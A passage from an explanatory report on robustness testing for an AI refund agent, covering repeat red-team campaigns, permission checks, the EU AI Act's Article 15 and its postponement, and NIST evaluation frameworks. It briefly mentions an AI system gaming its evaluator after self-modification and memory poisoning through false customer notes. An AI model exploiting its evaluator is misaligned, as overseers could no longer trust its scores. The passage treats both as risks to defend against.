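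If the provider updates the model every three months, repeating all 59 campaigns each time would take 4,720 expert hours a year, which almost no shop could provide. A small repeat doesn't establish much by itself, since 14 campaigns without a breach only rule out breach rates above about 19%. It is better to rest as much of the case as possible on parts of the system that rarely change. For example, evidence that the permission check blocks a forbidden payment remains valid when the model changes, provided the check's code, its records and the agent's access to them stay the same.

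Some changes happen without anyone releasing an update. The refund agent keeps notes on customers, and a false note can alter its decisions months later. Pan and colleagues want any system that modifies itself to save each change as a new version. They want somebody else to test each version and a person to confirm the important changes. They also warn that a higher score after such a change may only mean that the system has learned to exploit its evaluator.

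### What the rules require

The main legal requirement in the European Union is *Article 15* of the AI Act (European Commission), which requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical measures must deal with poisoned training data, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not set a maximum breach rate, a minimum effort needed for a breach or a required number of tests.

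These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law covers. Most systems in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, so Article 15 may never apply to it.

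A European standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, should add more detail. It went out for comment in May 2026 and is planned for publication in January 2027. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves a given security goal. These criteria need not be numerical limits. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if the Commission approves a standard and lists it in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the corresponding legal requirements (a presumption of conformity).

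In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the framework discusses "secure and resilient" AI and includes security assessment under measurement. The framework lets each organisation decide what level of risk is acceptable.

NIST's newer drafts concern how to test. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), was open for comment until October 2026. In its four stages, an organisation states its objectives, builds evaluations for its own situation, carries out the measurements and questions the resulting evidence. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with one-size-fits-all tests. NIST's *Towards Best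 Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a separate draft on automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST expected to avoid prescribing specific methods in a proposed international standard on testing because the field is changing so quickly.

NIST has also been working on security guidance specifically for AI. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that in May 2026 a NIST manager expected a draft cybersecurity profile that summer, along with sets of baseline controls for different kinds of AI system.

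Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a single limit on breach rates. The same rate could be tolerable for $200 refunds and disastrous for medical records, and Jackson complains that prescriptive standards have often forced developers to apply outdated techniques everywhere. But if nobody has agreed on a test, a company can call almost any level of robustness "appropriate". The shop can prevent this by having its contract with the company specify the 20 hours, the 5% limit, the 59 campaigns and the changes that require new campaigns.
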